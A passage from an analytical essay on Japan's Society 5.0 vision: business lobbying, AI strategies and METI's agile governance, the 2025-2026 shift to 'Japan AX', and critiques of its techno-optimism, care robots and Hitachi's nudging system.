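|---|---|
| July 2016: a basic law to promote the use of data | December 2016: parliament passed such a law |
| November 2016: 250 billion yen in new science funding | 10 billion yen in the 2018 budget for PRISM, a new research programme, and 32.5 billion in the 2017 supplementary budget for new themes in SIP, an existing one |
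| February 2017: five areas for joint projects | June 2017: a growth strategy named after Society 5.0, with five fields of its own |

The growth strategy is the clearest sign of Keidanren's influence. Until then, government documents had mostly used the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", and Yoshimura and Nagasato credit the change to strong pressure from Keidanren. Yoshimura worked for Keidanren and Nagasato had led one of its subcommittees, so both had reason to claim success. They were less happy with the data law, which they thought the government was not yet carrying out adequately. The two sums in the table, which are not the whole science budget, total 17 percent of what Keidanren requested.

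Lobbyists' proposals can also match government policy because lobbyists follow the government. Keidanren's first proposal came after the Fifth Plan, and JEITA did something similar ten years later. *IT/エレクトロニクス産業の競争力強化と日本の勝ち筋* (2026), which JEITA published on 31 March 2026, takes its three main headings from the Cabinet Office's innovation strategy of the year before. It still calls digital technology the key to achieving Society 5.0, although four days earlier the cabinet had adopted a Seventh Plan that barely used the term. Yet when JEITA (2026) sent the government 24 comments on the draft of that plan in February, it welcomed the draft and did not ask for Society 5.0 to return. It asked instead for such things as support for advanced electronic components and tax incentives for investment in research. If the industry had depended on the vision, JEITA would probably have defended it in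 these comments.

The third premise is the hardest to test. Nagasato, Yoshimura and Shinozaki (2018) wrote in *Realizing Society 5.0* that Japanese business welcomed the initiative, which they expected to make Japan more competitive. The council had openly wanted that too. Research budgets show what the state paid for, but not who eventually profited. Business and the public can also both gain, as when a company runs a good bus service in a mountain town. The charge matters most where their interests conflict, as they may over access to medical records.

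Business did not write the vision alone, since academics such as Harayama and Kishi took part, although researchers also stood to gain from a larger science budget. The Fifth Plan's promise of dialogue with the public is a weaker defence, because that dialogue cannot have reached very far if ordinary citizens still found the idea hard to picture in 2020.

Companies also have a practical claim to a large role, because they own much of the technology and know how to run it. The policy brief *Society 5.0: How will Japan Approach Data Capitalism* argues that the Japanese government has neither the ability nor the technology to lead Society 5.0 itself. Keidanren wrote in 2017 that the private sector could not achieve it alone. These are good reasons to have companies build the systems, but weaker reasons to let them choose what the systems are for, since a company can build a system without deciding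 its purpose.

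## Society 5.0 in AI policy, and the charge of techno-optimism

In March 2017, fourteen months after the cabinet adopted the Fifth Plan, a Japanese government council drew up the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy. The council chose productivity, health care and mobility as fields for the state and companies to work on together, with information security as a concern in all three. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* describes the three fields as priority areas of Society 5.0.

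The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Japan AI Strategy* summarises the council's three-phase roadmap. Companies would first use AI and data within separate services. Public use would then spread, and new industries would grow. In the last phase, the fields would connect and merge, much as the Fifth Plan's 11 systems were supposed to. Society 5.0 therefore gave the strategy its goal as well as a reason for choosing those fields.

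The government set limits two years later, in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019). It derived seven principles, addressed mainly to lawmakers and officials, from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven are human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe constitutional rights, and people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". The Cabinet Office also warned against a society that uses AI to control people's behaviour for the sake of efficiency.

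The same document describes an "AI-Ready Society", in which everyone learns the basics of AI, companies base their plans on using it, and all information is in a form that AI can analyse. Much of this is sensible, because people can't judge a tool they don't understand. But it requires society to adapt to AI, while the document's title implies that AI will adapt to society.

Official documents also differed on how much to expect from AI. The principles describe it as a key technology "to rescue society" from problems such as ageing and rural depopulation. In AI Strategy 2019, the Cabinet Office wrote that ageing, a shrinking population and decaying infrastructure "are not problems that can be solved with technologies such as AI", and that social arrangements had to change too. It presumably meant that AI could not solve them alone, since the rest of the strategy is about using AI. The strategy's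 stated purpose was still to help solve global problems "through the realization of Society 5.0".

### Agile governance

The principles did not specify how to enforce them. A study group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) worked on this from 2019 and published three reports between July 2020 and August 2022. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022) lists them as a series.

The group started from Society 5.0. Ordinary regulation depends on a ministry being able to write detailed rules for an industry, check that companies follow them and punish those that don't. METI (2021) argued that this breaks down when systems from different industries connect, keep changing and make decisions by themselves. Rules go out of date, outsiders cannot see what is happening, and after an accident it is hard to tell who caused it. METI therefore wanted the law to set goals, and the people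 who run a system to choose and keep revising how to meet them. It called this agile governance.

A town with bookable minibuses could apply METI's model as follows:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The town and the bus company study the roads, the passengers, the software and the existing law, and ask what could go wrong.
2. **Set goals.** They might decide that every resident should be able to reach the clinic within an hour, and that medical details should stay private.
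3. **Design the system.** This includes the technology, the rules for using it, and an office that handles complaints.
4. **Run it in the open.** The company monitors the service with live data and tells residents about its goals, risks and results.
5. **Evaluate.** If residents still miss appointments, the company returns to step 3 and changes the design.
6. **Look at the conditions again.** A self-driving bus or a new privacy law may change the risks, or make the original goal a poor one. The town then returns to step 1.

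METI calls returning to the design the "inner cycle", which most managers would recognise as plan-do-check-act. The outer cycle, in which the goals themselves can be revised, is more distinctive.

METI (2022) gave an example from industrial safety. Plants that handle high-pressure gas normally have to stop once a year for inspection. Since 2017, plants with networked sensors and advanced risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, but must still carry out inspections. Regulators accepted a different way of ensuring safety once companies could show that it worked.

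Gas plants have a fairly clear goal, but when a goal is vaguer, a company that misses its target can argue that conditions have changed and the target should too. METI gave companies the central role, moving them from "rule-taker to rule-maker", because they know most about their own systems, which is also a reason to watch them closely. Its safeguards were disclosure, remedies for people harmed, and participation by those affected. Yet METI conceded in 2022 that public comments and requests for documents had too little effect on what officials did, so one of the main checks on companies was already weak.

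### From Society 5.0 to "Japan AX"

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Its purpose clause mentions improving people's lives and developing the economy but doesn't use the term Society 5.0. This omission proves little, because laws last longer than slogans and drafters tend to leave slogans out of them. The AI Basic Plans are better evidence because they serve the same purpose as the AI strategies of 2017 and 2019.

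The cabinet adopted the first of these plans on 23 December 2025. In its draft, the Cabinet Office promised "Japan's resurgence" through "trustworthy AI" and aimed to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Society 5.0 appears in neither the slogan nor the chapter headings. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported the plan's warning that Japan lagged behind even some smaller economies in developing AI, and that the gap was growing. The Cabinet Office later quoted a passage in which the government called AI strategy the core of its "crisis-management investment" and "growth investment".

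Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by the following summer because AI was changing quickly. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Its slogan is "Japan AX", where AX stands for "AI transformation", which means redesigning decisions and work on the assumption that AI is available. Takaichi did not mention Society 5.0 when she presented the draft on 10 July. She promised concentrated investment in "vertical AI", built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which operates machines such as robots. The fields include defence, cybersecurity and industries that are short of workers.

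Part of the old vision has survived under the new name. In its overview of the draft, the Cabinet Office wants trustworthy AI to drive the whole of society, solve problems and strengthen the nation, which is close to the earlier promise to combine economic growth with solutions to social problems. The overview also promises "responsible agile governance", so the model METI derived from Society 5.0 has outlasted it. The emphasis on national power is new. In November 2026, Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* reported that the government would write its ambition to be the leading AI nation after those two into its national security documents. AX is supposed to help Japan catch up within the present information society, which Society 5.0 was supposed to succeed.

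### Who decides in a human-centred society?

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, made the strongest recent defence of the original vision in Asia Times in July 2026. Krikke contrasts Society 5.0 with Western debates about whether AI will acquire goals of its own. In his account, Japan treats AI as a service inside a larger system, and sees progress more in better coordination between hospitals, vehicles and power networks than in a cleverer model. He argues that automated systems may control a car or detect a disease, but people and institutions decide what these systems are for.

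This fits the Social Principles, but fits METI's reports less well. METI (2022) wrote that in Society 4.0 people still read X-rays and decided on loans, while AI in Society 5.0 would be expected to make autonomous decisions on people's behalf. Its 2021 report listed the decision-makers of earlier societies as "only humans" and those of Society 5.0 as "humans + AI and systems". A bank's system might therefore reject a loan application with no human involved. Krikke can reply that the bank still chose the purpose, but the applicant did not choose it, and no one looked at the application.

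Services that anticipate needs are the harder case. On 26 October 2026 the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI discussed what Japan should look like in 2030, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). The panel's secretariat proposed that public support should reach people who have not applied for it. Officials would link government data, and AI would identify who needed help. The proposal revives the Fifth Plan's idea of meeting needs before people express them and applies it to welfare payments.

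A 78-year-old widower whose income falls when his wife dies currently has to find out that a benefit exists and fill in the forms, and he may do neither. Under the proposal, software would detect the death and the lower income, and the town would pay him. Parliament chose the purpose of the benefit, so Krikke is right up to this point. But someone must also define "in need" in terms that software can detect, which means deciding how large a fall in income counts, whether savings matter, and how many wrong payments to accept in order to miss fewer people. These are decisions about ends, even though they look like technical settings, because each one changes who gets help.

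The proposal also changes what happens when the system makes a mistake. A person who applies and is turned down can dispute the refusal, but a person whom the software overlooks may never learn that there was anything to dispute. The town could prevent much of this by continuing to accept applications, telling people which data it used and letting them decline. With those rules, the widower would probably have more control over his life than he has now, because he cannot choose to claim a benefit he has never heard of.

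The secretariat asked the panel what society should entrust to AI, what people should keep, and who should answer for the results. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute and sits on the panel, urged officials who turn laws into computer code to leave room for interpretations that protect people. These questions were still open ten years after the Fifth Plan. University Journal Online reported that an earlier Cabinet Office council had already worried about AI services that manipulate people's feelings and behaviour without their knowledge.

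They are also becoming more difficult. In its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wrote that AI is shifting "from a mere tool to an actor", meaning agentic AI, which receives a goal, then plans and carries out the steps by itself. Each step is a small goal that no person chose. Krikke's distinction between means and ends still works for a thermostat, but an agent that handles someone's whole welfare case would set its own goals many times a day. "Human-centred" is better understood as a rule that officials have to enforce than as a feature that Japanese AI already has.

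### Does Society 5.0 trust too much in technology?

Techno-optimism is the belief that new technology will solve social problems largely by itself. Critics who see it in Society 5.0 argue that Japan's problems have social or political causes, that technology relieves the symptoms without removing those causes, and that supporters play down the drawbacks. If they are right, the government has relied on technology when it should have changed policy.

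Immigration policy is the critics' best example of a political cause. In *Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation*, the German Institute for Japanese Studies' report on a 2023 workshop, Celia Spoden describes a long-standing government strategy of using technology instead of immigrants to cope with an ageing society. Officials have also looked for extra workers among older people and among women who do unpaid care. The shortage of workers is therefore partly a result of policy choices that a government could change.

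In *Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Kushida (2024) accepts that Japan is unwilling "for now, at least" to admit immigrants on a large scale, but argues that the labor shortage exists whatever caused it. The average farmer was 69.5 years old in 2021, and the average taxi driver was 60 in 2019. Where rural bus routes are closing for lack of drivers, an automated minibus doesn't displace anyone. Kushida distinguishes automation, which replaces workers, from augmentation, which lets them do more. For example, construction machines with built-in guidance allow people with little training to do work that once took years to learn, and a single driver can lead a convoy of two or three driverless trucks.

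This is a good answer to the claim that technology merely treats symptoms, because a bus does solve the problem of a village without one. It is a weaker defence of Society 5.0 as a policy. Kushida finds that companies, with government support, are driving these changes because they cannot hire enough people, a reason they would have had without a national vision.

The critics' best evidence comes from care for older people. The anthropologist James Wright observed staff and residents at a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots: Hug, which helps to lift people; Paro, a robotic seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises. The machines were supposed to give care workers more time for residents, but in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright found that the robots tended to create work. Staff had to move, set up, clean and watch over them, and soon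 stopped using Hug.

One care home is a small sample, and its robots were far less capable than those engineers can build now, but the evidence from other care homes was similar. At the 2023 workshop, Wright said that despite heavy investment, care homes had not widely adopted robots, and that robots had done little to ease the shortage of care workers. Generative AI had not spread far in care either. In a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, which the Cabinet Office showed its panel, only 8.9 percent of those in medicine, care and welfare said their workplace had introduced or was trying it, compared with 46.8 percent in information and communications. Kushida himself rejects as "naïve and simplistic" the suggestion that robots can look after the elderly and so solve Japan's problems. The secretariat's current proposal for medicine is more modest. AI would draft nursing records and referral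 letters, which seems more likely to help than a machine that lifts people, since staff wouldn't have to move equipment from room to room.

The philosopher Glenn McLaren makes the most sweeping criticism of Society 5.0's potential harms. In *Why the Future Needs Ecological Civilization and Not Society 5.0*, McLaren (2021) predicts a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, which controls people by keeping them content. He argues that a system can anticipate everyone's needs only by watching everyone, and that companies such as Hitachi would profit from the data. He also argues that people who never meet an obstacle would stop developing, intellectually and morally, and become "comfortable idiots". He adds that supporters promise to cut waste but ignore the energy and materials that AI consumes.

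The point about surveillance is sound, because the loop of sensors and predictions needs detailed data about people. The argument about obstacles is too broad. A lift to the clinic removes an obstacle for an 80-year-old, but it is hard to believe that this harms her character. McLaren's fear makes more sense for systems that choose people's goals for them than for systems that help people reach goals they already have. He also relies mostly on general critics of AI, and acknowledges that he found little direct criticism of Society 5.0.

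McLaren fears a system that works too well, while Wright described systems that barely worked. Japan's pandemic contact-tracing app, COCOA, had faults that went uncorrected for months. The national identity system, My Number, exposed the personal information of thousands of people, and holders returned almost half a million cards. Both critics could still be right, since an incompetent system can collect a lot of data and then lose it. But Wright's examples suggest that total control is a long way off, and they show that the Japanese public does not automatically accept such technology.

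Officials acknowledged these dangers. In 2015 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation warned about cyberattacks with physical effects and asked for ways to measure social costs. METI (2021) listed privacy, unpredictable AI, unclear liability and cyberattacks as problems that could prevent Society 5.0 altogether, and expected power to become more concentrated than before. The charge that supporters hid the dangers is therefore wrong. A fairer complaint is that they treated each danger as something to manage on the way to Society 5.0, and never as a possible reason to build less of it.

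Some of the sharpest doubts came from people developing the idea. McLaren quotes a 2020 book by researchers from Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, who admitted that Society 5.0 "remains somewhat ephemeral in terms of its key ideas". They compared Society 5.0 to an air conditioner, but pointed out that well-being, unlike temperature, mostly cannot be measured, and that what suits society may not suit the individuals in it.

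Kato, Kudo and colleagues (2022), a separate group at Hitachi's laboratory in Kyoto, went further in *Social Co-OS*. They argued that nobody can turn everything about a society into data, and that people do not always act as data would suggest. They concluded that a complete digital twin is impossible and that the aim of optimising the whole of society "must be revised". They proposed two connected loops. In the slow loop, people debate what they want while computers simulate the effects of each option and suggest compromises. In the fast loop, computers monitor individuals' behaviour and nudge it towards what the group has agreed.

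The slow loop is an answer to the critics, because it puts politics back into a scheme that had mostly left it out. But the fast loop revives the worry about control. To tailor the nudges, the group tried to infer people's personalities from sensors on furniture and appliances in a simulated home. They compared 47 measures of behaviour with five personality traits. The strongest correlation they reported was 0.49, between neuroticism and the movement of a small desk, and the best results for the other traits were between 0.21 and 0.37. This evidence is weak, because with 235 comparisons, about 12 would pass their significance test by chance even if the sensor data were unrelated to personality.

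*Cyber-human social co-operating system* (Kato, Owa and colleagues, 2025) presents a working software version of the design. It includes a policy simulator, a tool for building consensus and a "behavior change promoter", which ranks ways of getting people to cooperate. The personality test is now an online questionnaire, so people know they are taking it. The group demonstrated the software on simulated examples and left trials in real communities for later. Those trials would need to establish what happens to a resident who takes part in the debate, loses the vote and does not want to be nudged.
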